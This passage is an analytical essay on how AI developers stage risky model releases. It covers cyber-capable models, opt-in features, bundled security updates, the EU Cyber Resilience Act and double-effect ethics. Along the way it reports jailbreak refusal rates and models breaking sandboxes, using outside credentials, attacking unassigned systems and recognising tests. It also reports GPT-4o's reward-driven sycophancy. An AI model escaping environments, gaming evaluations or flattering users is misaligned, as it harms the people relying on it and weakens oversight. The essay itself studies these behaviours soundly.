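To learn about misuse before a wide release, a developer has to pay people to attempt it. Such tests measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, not how often people will try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to the model's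 refusals, so this calculation does not estimate the true risk. But it shows why a low failure rate per request gives less protection against a persistent attacker than against an occasional one.

### GPT-2 and the publication of weights

OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model came in four sizes, and the company feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the smallest in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

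Between these steps, OpenAI and its research partners studied how persuasive the models' text was and how well software could detect it. Researchers at Cornell University had readers rate the credibility of texts from three of the models. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the second-smallest model, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest model. It also reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was weaker support, because propagandists do not announce what software they use and only the smaller models had been available to them.

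Outside developers limited how long OpenAI could usefully withhold its model. In August 2019, two recent computer science graduates published one of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics had also complained that withholding OpenAI's model kept independent researchers from examining it.

At each step OpenAI could have decided not to publish a larger model, but it could not have taken back the copies people already had. Limiting the first group of recipients doesn't help much either, since any of them can pass the model on. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

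A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model first to find ordinary faults. However, the hosted version has safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove. The developer would still need testers to attack and retrain the model without those safeguards. These tests would have to be finished before publication, because the developer has no later stage of the release in which to act on the results.

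### From Mythos Preview to a public model

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview on hosted access, starting with about 50 organisations on April 7, 2026. On June 2 it added about 150 more, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

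That last step came surprisingly soon. When Anthropic announced the June 2 expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it wrote that it still lacked the safeguards general access would require. The step may have come so soon partly because the company settled for Fable 5's broad classifiers instead of waiting for more precise ones.

Anthropic learned a good deal about the needed component from the restricted stage. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla made 271 additional Firefox fixes in April, more than 20 times its monthly average. Between April and July, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic's scans of open-source software added 5,500. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical by October. These figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the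 true impact to be at least five times higher (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*).

When Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a programme of support for defenders, in October, it acknowledged that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. This suggests that speed of repair matters, because attackers with a comparable model could use a newly disclosed flaw long before most people have installed the repair.

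Anthropic could not learn from the partners' experience whether its safeguards would stop attackers among the public, since the partners were vetted and had little reason to get around the safeguards. It relied instead on tests of Fable 5 before the launch. The restricted stage made the public release safer mainly by giving defenders two months to repair software first. Competition made it hard to extend that period. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered vetted users its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Desmarais reports in *OpenAI unveils cybersecurity model with limited rollout days after Anthropic's model*.

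Mythos 5 later became unavailable when the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. This shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn and brought back, but it is not an example of a developer following its own stopping rule, because the government prompted the withdrawal.

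### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI had to set conditions for GPT-6 Astra before any outsider used the model. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

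OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. Internal use was a stage with its own risks, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had been in an OpenAI test, though Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI also held back larger training runs for future versions and restarted the main one on August 28.

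By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra's capability was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In another assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a web page.

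OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had not been told to attack. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the model was given a very hard task, and the surrounding systems offered a shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble real use. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

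Anthropic ran into a related problem in November. In more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Test runs that a model recognises may not be a fair sample of later use, and adding more of them cannot correct this.

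OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days can expose frequent faults, such as classifiers that interrupt ordinary work, but not faults that are rare or slow to appear. So most of what OpenAI learned about Astra's dangers before the public release had to come from the preceding weeks of testing.

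OpenAI released the riskier component, advanced cyber work, more slowly. It limited access to a small group of testers at first and planned to add approved defenders on Daybreak Blue later. It expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and acknowledged that the limits would stop some businesses and agencies from repairing weaknesses (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

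### Access in November 2026

On November 5, OpenAI extended early access to Astra's defensive skills, through Daybreak Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, 2026). That access is still strictly limited. In a test of remote attacks on machines, Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws*, 2026).

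In the same announcement, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer and the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a select few of them. It thus gives each new model to a small group first, while the wider group gets its predecessor. This limits who has the newest attack capabilities for a while, but most defenders always have a weaker model than the best available.

In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and an older vetting scheme into a programme with three levels. Security teams, maintainers of open-source software and some individual researchers can apply for the defensive level, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. Organisations that simulate attacks can apply for the second level. The third, for testing systems such as power grids, took in the existing Glasswing members. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*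 (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, each attempted five times. For users without approval, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. The model completed four attempts at the defensive level and 34 at the second. If the 50 blocked attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 6%, but they cover only ten tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

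On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust, but fewer blocks could mean either that Fable 5.2 interrupts less harmless work or that it lets more dangerous requests through.

Access to Mythos now extends well beyond the first partners. Project Glasswing initially had no Indian members, and an Indian industry association reportedly protested. In November Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2 (The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Business customers outside the vetting programme can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws through Claude Security,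 a product that tracks the repairs.

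## Letting users decline the riskier part

A developer can also let each user decide whether to take the riskier component. US parents have a similar choice between the combined MMRV vaccine and separate injections.

A switch in a settings menu doesn't always give users a real choice. Suppose a browser update repairs a security flaw and adds an AI assistant that reads every page users open. They can decline the assistant without losing the repair only if the repair works on its own. The penalty for declining also has to be small, because a fee, the loss of unrelated features or a daily reminder would push users to accept. They have to know what the assistant does with the pages before it starts reading them. They must also be able to change their minds later, which requires a way to turn the assistant off and delete what it has collected.

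### Opt-in, opt-out and removable components

An opt-in component stays off until the user turns it on, and an opt-out component stays on until the user turns it off. The user has the same choice either way, but many people keep the default. Changing it takes effort, some people never learn that they can, and others assume the developer recommends it.

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. One group were non-donors by default, and 42% of them chose to donate. A second group were donors by default, and 82% of them stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% of them agreed to donate. The question was hypothetical, but the third group's answers suggest that many people in the first would have agreed if they had been made to choose. When a component is on or off by default, its uptake is therefore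 weak evidence of whether people want it.

Suppose 10% of users change a setting from its default. Among 10 million users, an opt-in component would reach 1 million and an opt-out component would reach 9 million. A developer that is unsure about a component's risks can therefore limit exposure by making it opt-in. For a needed component, such as a security repair, the same reasoning favours turning it on by default and letting people opt out.

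A removable component is one that the user can delete. Deleting a component protects the user more than turning it off, because an intruder, an employer or a later update might turn it on again. Whether a component is removable is separate from whether it is on by default, since a developer can install it switched off and still give the user no way to delete it.

### Why people put off security updates

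When a developer bundles a security repair with new features, users can't decline the features without also declining the repair. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed by Updates*, interviewed 37 Windows users without specialist knowledge. Some had stopped installing updates after one changed a program they liked. They also found it hard to judge whether an update was worth the trouble. Users notice a redesigned menu immediately, but they usually can't see any effect from a successful security repair. The study was too small to show how common this is, but it shows how an unwelcome feature can make people avoid later repairs too.

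Delay in installing a repair is dangerous partly because, once the repair is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after it. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Two months later, the WannaCry program used that flaw to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The victims had many reasons for not installing the repair, and nobody has shown that bundling was an important one. But the attack shows how much harm a two-month delay can do, and AI models that write exploits in minutes leave people less time to install repairs.

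Separating the repair can cause delay, because the developer has another version to test. Suppose a million people use a program. If the developer ships the repair alone, 900,000 install it promptly, but if the developer bundles it with a redesign, only 600,000 do. The 300,000 who would have promptly installed the repair alone wait 30 days instead, so bundling adds 9 million user-days of exposure. Each day the repair is delayed for everyone adds a million, so separation is better if it delays the repair by less than nine days. The limit is higher if attackers don't know about the flaw until the repair is released, because the days before release are then less dangerous.

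### Windows updates since 2016

Until October 2016, people with Windows 7 or 8.1 could install Microsoft's fixes one by one and skip any that caused trouble. Microsoft then combined them into a cumulative monthly package, so each month's package also contained the earlier fixes. Windows 10 had worked this way since its release in 2015.

Microsoft argued that having different combinations of patches on different computers had caused errors and made testing harder. Twenty optional patches allow more than a million combinations (2²⁰), too many for any company to test. Cumulative packages, which include earlier patches, also protect people who would otherwise have missed one. But an administrator who found that one patch broke an important program now had to accept that patch or refuse the whole package.

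For organisations using Windows 7 and 8.1, Microsoft also published a smaller package with only that month's security repairs. This was only a partial option because Microsoft didn't offer it through the ordinary update service that most home users relied on. What the package contained also depended on what Microsoft counted as security. In July 2019, customers who had chosen the Windows 7 package to avoid non-security additions received a tool that checked whether their computer was ready for a newer Windows and sent data to Microsoft.

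Microsoft now separates repairs from features more through yearly versions and settings than through separate packages. It releases a new version of Windows 11 each year and repairs each version for two years on home computers, so people can put off the larger changes for a while. Some new features also arrive in the monthly updates. On computers whose updates a company manages, Microsoft leaves the more disruptive ones off until the administrator turns them on or the next yearly version arrives. The company can therefore install the repairs without the new behaviour, even though the code for it is on the machine.

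Users who stay on an old version may still eventually have to pay or meet other conditions to keep it secure. When Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, many older computers could not run Windows 11. Microsoft offered home users another year of security updates, but those outside Europe had to pay $30, spend reward points or back up their settings to Microsoft's servers.

### Security repairs for older versions of iOS

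When Apple released iOS 15 for iPhones in September 2021, it let people stay on iOS 14 and keep receiving important security updates. Apple published its last iOS 14 security update that October and said in January 2022 that it had always meant the option to be temporary. People who had declined the new features then had to accept them to get further security updates.

Apple did something similar after releasing iOS 26 in September 2025. At first it offered fixes for iOS 18 to everyone who stayed on iOS 18. From December it offered them only for phones too old to run iOS 26, and told owners of newer phones to upgrade. Apple was still writing fixes for the older phones, so it could evidently provide them separately from iOS 26. Offering them for newer phones too would only have added the expense of testing more models.

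In March 2026 security researchers described DarkSword, a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone running certain versions of iOS 18 when its owner visited a compromised website. On April 1 Apple made its latest iOS 18 fix available to iPhones that could run iOS 26. This was an exception to Apple's practice, so people who chose to stay on iOS 18 could not have counted on it.

From 2023, Apple could also send an urgent fix to an iPhone without a full update, and the owner could remove it. One fix in July 2023 stopped some websites from displaying properly, and Apple soon replaced it. Installing a fix quickly is less risky when the owner can undo it. Apple continued this approach in iOS 26 as Background Security Improvements. These fixes are for people on the newest version, so owners can get them without waiting for the next small update, but they must already have installed the last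 big one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, from phone apps to baby monitors, to provide new security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible" (Annex I, Part II, point 2). One aim, according to recital 57, is that people should not have to install new functions just to get the latest security fixes.

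Where automatic security updates are suitable, the Act requires manufacturers to turn them on by default, tell users about available updates, and let them postpone an update or opt out easily. Recital 56 excludes products for which people would not expect automatic updates, such as those in factories, where an update could interrupt operations. Manufacturers generally have to provide security updates for free.

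The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain when it is feasible to separate a security fix from other changes. In one example, a smart-home device fails to check properly whether it is connected to a genuine server. The manufacturer can correct that check alone, so it should not add other changes to the update. In another, a PDF reader has a flaw in the part that interprets files. Repairing it requires a stricter replacement, which may reject some files that used to open. The manufacturer can ship the repair and the change in behaviour together, because the change is part of the repair.

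A repair can also remove a function. If people can reach the same feature through a website, an app and a command line, and one of these has a flaw, the manufacturer may decide to close that route. Under the staff's reading, then, the law permits a manufacturer to combine a fix with a change in function when the change is part of the repair, but not when the two are combined because of its release schedule.

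#### The exception for new versions

Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that releases a substantially modified version of its software may limit its repairs to that version. Users of earlier versions must be able to get the new one free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware or software.

Suppose a company sells a photo editor, later releases a new version with an assistant that sends photos to the company's servers, and then finds a flaw in both versions. If the new version is free and runs on the same computers, the company is allowed to fix only the new one. A customer who doesn't want the assistant then has to install the new version or keep a vulnerable program, unless the company lets her turn the assistant off. The separation rule still applies to later fixes for the new version, but it doesn't help her stay on the old one. The exception brings back much of the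 coupling that recital 57 was meant to prevent.

A practical reason for this is that a company that releases several versions a year would otherwise have to write and test each fix for all of them, for a support period that usually lasts at least five years. That work could slow fixes for everyone, and a small company might not manage it.

The law is stricter when an old device cannot run the new version. Under recital 40, which European Commission staff quote, a phone maker should, until the support period ends, keep patching the latest operating system the phone can run. Apple did something close to this in late 2025. It kept patching iOS 18 for phones that could not run iOS 26 and expected everyone else to accept a free upgrade, so Article 13(10) would probably have allowed this approach.

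Much depends on what counts as an extra cost. The Commission's guidance of July 27, 2026, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, limits the term to burdens beyond those normally expected with software updates, "such as mandatory purchases of new hardware". Replacing infrastructure and fundamentally changing the operating environment also count. The hours a company spends on routine tests of the new version probably don't count. A feature that the user considers a risk to her privacy doesn't seem to count either, although it may be her main reason for refusing the upgrade.

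Manufacturers can't avoid scrutiny of a large change by calling it a security update. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that under the guidance such an update may count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or introduces risks the manufacturer had not assessed. A material change in where data flows might qualify. The law then treats the updated product as a new one, and the manufacturer has to show again that it meets the requirements. This protects users from an unexamined risk but doesn't give them a right to decline the change.

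The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has approved the content but will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

The duty to separate updates applies from December 11, 2027. Products that were on the market before that date fall under it only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. It will therefore be some time before anyone can measure whether separate updates lead more people to install fixes. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 11, 2026, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes.

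Many AI models will be outside the rule. An app installed on a phone is a product under the Act, and the remote processing it needs to work can count as part of it. Software that runs on a company's own servers is not a product merely because people use it through a browser. So the rule may cover some changes to a chatbot's app but not changes to its website.

### Microsoft Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new class of Windows laptops with AI chips. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and analyses it on the computer, so that users can later search for things they remember seeing. The laptop and the rest of Windows work without Recall, but Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on new machines and let users switch it off or exclude particular apps and websites.

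Security researchers objected that Recall would collect a person's most sensitive information in one place. The early version did not hide passwords or account numbers that appeared on the screen. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, found that it kept the text from its screenshots in an ordinary database that a malicious program running under the owner's account could read. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a tool that copied the database's contents. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. An off switch would not have helped owners who didn't know their computer was keeping these records.

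On June 7 Microsoft made Recall opt-in. It also added encryption and required owners to verify their identity through Windows Hello, with a face, fingerprint or PIN, before they could search the images. A week later it dropped Recall from the laptops' June 18 launch. In September it announced that owners would be able to uninstall the feature. Testers received the new version in November, and Microsoft released it generally for these laptops in April 2025.

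Recall is now much closer to a real option. The owner decides during set-up, before any recording starts, and loses only the search feature if she declines. If she accepts, she can later delete the images or the feature itself. Recall was still opt-in in 2026. The protection for people who accept it remains disputed, but that dispute no longer affects people who never turned it on. A filter is supposed to leave out passwords and card numbers, but testers have found that it misses some. In April 2026 Hagenah published a new version of his tool, which collects the data after the owner has unlocked Recall. Microsoft did not regard this as a bypass of its protections.

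### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some changes to an AI model reach all users at once, and users can't turn them off. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, what the model remembered about a person, and newer data. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately and then combines them in one model. During training, a program scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree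 with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is the kind of harmful interaction that separate estimates miss. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

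By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Until then, users had not been able to choose the previous version themselves. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users could not have known what they were getting.

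In its first post about the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It later planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and explain even small changes. But volunteers may like a flattering model as much as the earlier testers did, so OpenAI would still need to measure flattery directly.

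### GPT-4o as a choice

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it presented as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. The next day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it did so within a week. People with free accounts had to use GPT-5.

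OpenAI reversed the usual direction of an optional release by making the safer model the default and letting people go back to GPT-4o, which was known to flatter users. Users could compare the two models and switch at any time, which made the choice better informed than in April. But someone who feels understood may not notice that the model agrees with everything. The people who most wanted GPT-4o may also have included those it could harm most. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and blamed his conversations with the model. OpenAI denied responsibility.

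In September, OpenAI narrowed the option by starting to send some emotionally sensitive messages to a more cautious model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Some customers objected that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen. The change may have protected people in distress, but it overrode their choice when they and OpenAI were most likely to disagree about which model to use.

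On February 13, 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates demand, because most users had free accounts and could not choose the model, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was still a large number of people. People can keep using an old program on their own computers, though without new fixes, but they can use a model on a company's servers only as long as the company keeps running it.

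### People who did not choose

Letting users decline a component protects those who do, but it doesn't protect anyone the component may harm when someone else accepts it. If a woman keeps Recall off and her friend turns it on, his computer may still save the messages she sends him, and she is never asked to agree. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Windows from capturing its conversations by default, but a person cannot do the same for everything she writes to others. A sycophantic model can also harm people who don't use it. If it encourages a user's anger at his wife, she bears some of the consequences.

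Declining can also harm other people. An owner who refuses a security update may accept the risk to his own files, but malware such as WannaCry can use his computer to attack other computers. This is a reason to make security fixes harder to refuse than new features, and a developer who separates the two can do that without forcing the features on anyone.

Consent matters morally, but for a dual-use capability, most of the people at risk are not the users who are asked. Suppose an AI developer offers exploit-writing as an opt-in feature to a million users. Even if 990,000 leave it off, server owners are hardly any safer, because everyone who wants to attack a server will turn it on. To protect server owners, the developer has to control who can turn the feature on or make it less dangerous.

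## The ethics of accepting a risk in order to meet a need

A developer that releases a model able to attack servers puts their owners in danger without asking them, so it owes them a justification. For a model that can both repair and attack software, the usual argument runs as follows:

1. The need is serious, because criminals are already breaking into systems through flaws that the model could help to repair.
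2. The developer foresees that some people will use the model for attacks but does not intend them to.
3. The attacks are not the means by which the model does good.
4. The benefit is large enough to justify the expected harm.

Philosophers trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the four conditions that Catholic writers later drew from this argument. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and the reason for allowing the harm must be proportionately serious.

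The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. A test that only adds up benefits and harms would give the same result for both if their totals matched. Under the doctrine, the first pilot may be acting permissibly, but the second is not.

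A good intention is not enough by itself to justify a foreseen harm. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He could not excuse this by saying that he foresaw the death but did not intend it.

### Harm through other people's choices

An AI model usually harms a server owner only after somebody else decides to attack, unlike a pilot whose own bombs kill civilians. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, examine the same situation in research. Their main example is an Australian project to control plagues of mice with an infectious contraceptive. The scientists added a gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They published the result in 2001, raising the fear that somebody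 could use a similar method to make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

Miller and Selgelid hold that those scientists face the dilemma even though they meant no harm, because their work gives others the means to do harm. Almost any developer can say that it does not want its customers to commit crimes, so the condition about intention rules out very few releases.

Double effect requires a developer to weigh all the harm it foresees, including harm that other people will do. It therefore does not support a developer who argues that misuse is the responsibility of the misuser and the police. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) discusses a similar view among scientists, who have often claimed that they may decide what to research without morally appraising its likely uses.

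A developer can consider how much of the harm depends on its own release. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, the release adds few attacks. But it also adds less benefit, because defenders can download that model too. A developer that accounts for the existing model only when estimating the harm will overstate the case for release.

These estimates are also unreliable. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could have predicted a vaccine-resistant smallpox from work on mouse contraception. Attackers and defenders react to one another, so past misuse is only a rough guide to future misuse.

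### When one skill does both the good and the harm

A model that repairs and attacks software with the same skill can still satisfy the condition about means, because the condition applies to the harm rather than the skill. The test is whether the benefit would remain if the harm never happened. If no criminal ever used the model, defenders could still find and repair flaws with it, so the criminal attacks are a side effect. Similarly, a security tester who writes an exploit and runs it on her own server uses an attack as a means, but she harms nobody.

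Suppose instead that a developer releases an attack tool to frighten companies that have neglected their security. The plan depends on the attacks, because without them the companies would have less reason to act. This release would be wrong under the doctrine of double effect, even if it led to the same number of repairs and break-ins as the other release.

Some philosophers think this gives the developer's intentions too much importance. T. M. Scanlon argues that a bad intention shows a fault in how someone reasoned but does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong. A server owner who has lost his data might agree, since his loss is the same whether the harm was intended or a side effect.

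The line between means and side effects is also easy to manipulate. The developer with the attack tool could claim that it only needed companies to fear attacks, and that the attacks were a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some harms are so close to the means that it is unclear whether the agent intends them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. It also cites experiments by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it. So critics and supporters of a release may disagree about what the developer intended because they already disagree about the release.

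The philosopher Warren Quinn argued instead that harm needs a stronger justification when it comes to people because the agent deliberately involved them to further a purpose. That covers some cases where nobody wants the harm, and a staged release may be one of them. A developer that gives a product to 10,000 people first, partly to learn how it affects them, hopes that none of them will be harmed. But it is using their exposure to protect later users, and any harm they suffer comes from that exposure. Unlike participants in a vaccine trial, who have agreed to this role, people who receive an automatic update a day before everyone else usually don't know they are being used this way.

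### Whether a less harmful way exists

The four conditions do not require a developer to meet the need in the least harmful way it can. Aquinas had set a similar requirement when he limited self-defence to necessary force. Some versions of double effect include it, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer made it more demanding. He argued in 1977 that people who foresee harming others must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. By that standard, a developer may be obliged to choose a safer release even if it is less profitable.

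Disputes about releases are about this condition more often than any other. The case against opioid tablets with 750 mg of paracetamol was that tablets with less paracetamol would be enough. Nobody thought the makers wanted to damage livers, or doubted that patients needed pain relief. Microsoft could give no specific reason for mixing its browser's code into Windows. In Japan in 1975, by contrast, doctors had no safer vaccine that protected children against whooping cough, so continuing with the old one would have met the condition. The argument over the combined MMRV vaccine is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about whether separate injections meet the need if some children miss one.

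For an AI model, the condition covers restricting access as well as removing a capability from the weights. Anthropic could not remove the attack skill from Claude Mythos Preview, but it could restrict who used the model. An unrestricted public release would therefore have failed the condition, even though no separate repair model existed.

Miller and Selgelid also recommend looking for a third option before weighing the two that seem available. Instead of publishing a dangerous finding in full or suppressing it, for example, a journal could omit the details needed to repeat the experiment and give them only to researchers with security clearance. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) likewise asks scientists to consider whether another approach would bring similar benefits with less risk. Such options also have drawbacks. Scientists who defended publication of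 the mousepox study replied that other researchers must be able to repeat an experiment to check it, and that a discovery in one field may unexpectedly matter in another.

Some harm will remain even after the developer has chosen the safest option, and the developer may still owe something to the people exposed to it. Customary international law requires armed forces to warn civilians before an attack where circumstances permit, and to move them away from military targets where feasible. The encyclopedia entry notes that philosophers never mention these duties in their stories about the bomber pilot. An AI developer's comparable duty would be to tell software maintainers about flaws, and give them time to make fixes, before releasing a capable model to the public.

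Critics of double effect argue that more specific duties like these determine whether an act is permissible, and that the demand for a proportionate reason is too vague to settle anything. They seem largely right about product releases. Someone who thinks intentions are irrelevant can still hold that a developer must not cause harm it could easily avoid.

### Horton's rescue case

If it is wrong to ship a package when a safer version is available, a developer might decide to ship nothing. The philosopher Joe Horton described a puzzle with this structure in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, lose both her arms saving one child, or lose both her arms saving both children.

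It seems permissible for her to save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. It seems to follow that she ought to save neither child rather than only one. Horton found that conclusion implausible. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer, 2019) quotes him as writing that the best moral view "would not discourage you from saving the one child".

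Suppose a developer can release nothing, release a needed component A with a riskier component B, or release A alone at no extra cost. Releasing nothing may be permissible, but releasing B with A seems wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer that refuses to separate them ought to release nothing. In the earlier example, the package is worth 55 a year and A alone is worth 90. If this developer followed a rule against inferior releases, people would lose the 55 a year that the package would have provided.

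Horton's solution is to deny that doing nothing is always permissible. A bystander who is willing to give up her arms can't use that sacrifice as an excuse for not saving both children, so she ought to save both. If she won't, she ought to do the next best thing and save one. A developer that is willing to bear the burden of a release therefore ought to release A alone, and if it won't do that, it ought to release the package.

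Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, sees two difficulties with this. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever goes beyond their duty, because being willing to make the sacrifice already creates the duty. It also requires less of selfish people. A bystander who would never give up her arms may walk away, while one who was willing but decided against it has done wrong.

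Kerah Gordon-Solmon makes a related argument in the abstract of a talk hosted by NYU (2020), that the bystander's freedom to do nothing protects only her interest in keeping her arms. Once she gives them up, she has no protected interest left to justify leaving a child behind. Similarly, the burden of a release might excuse a developer from making one, but it does not excuse including B if nothing would be lost by leaving B out.

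Pummer instead rejects the step from the two judgements to the conclusion. He imagines a bystander who can save a hundred children by pressing a button that also drops her into burning coals. A second button would do the same, but would also save another child's foot. She is allowed to press neither. Pressing the first button is wrong, because it lets a child lose a foot for no reason. Yet it would be absurd to tell her that if she won't press the second button, she must let all hundred children die.

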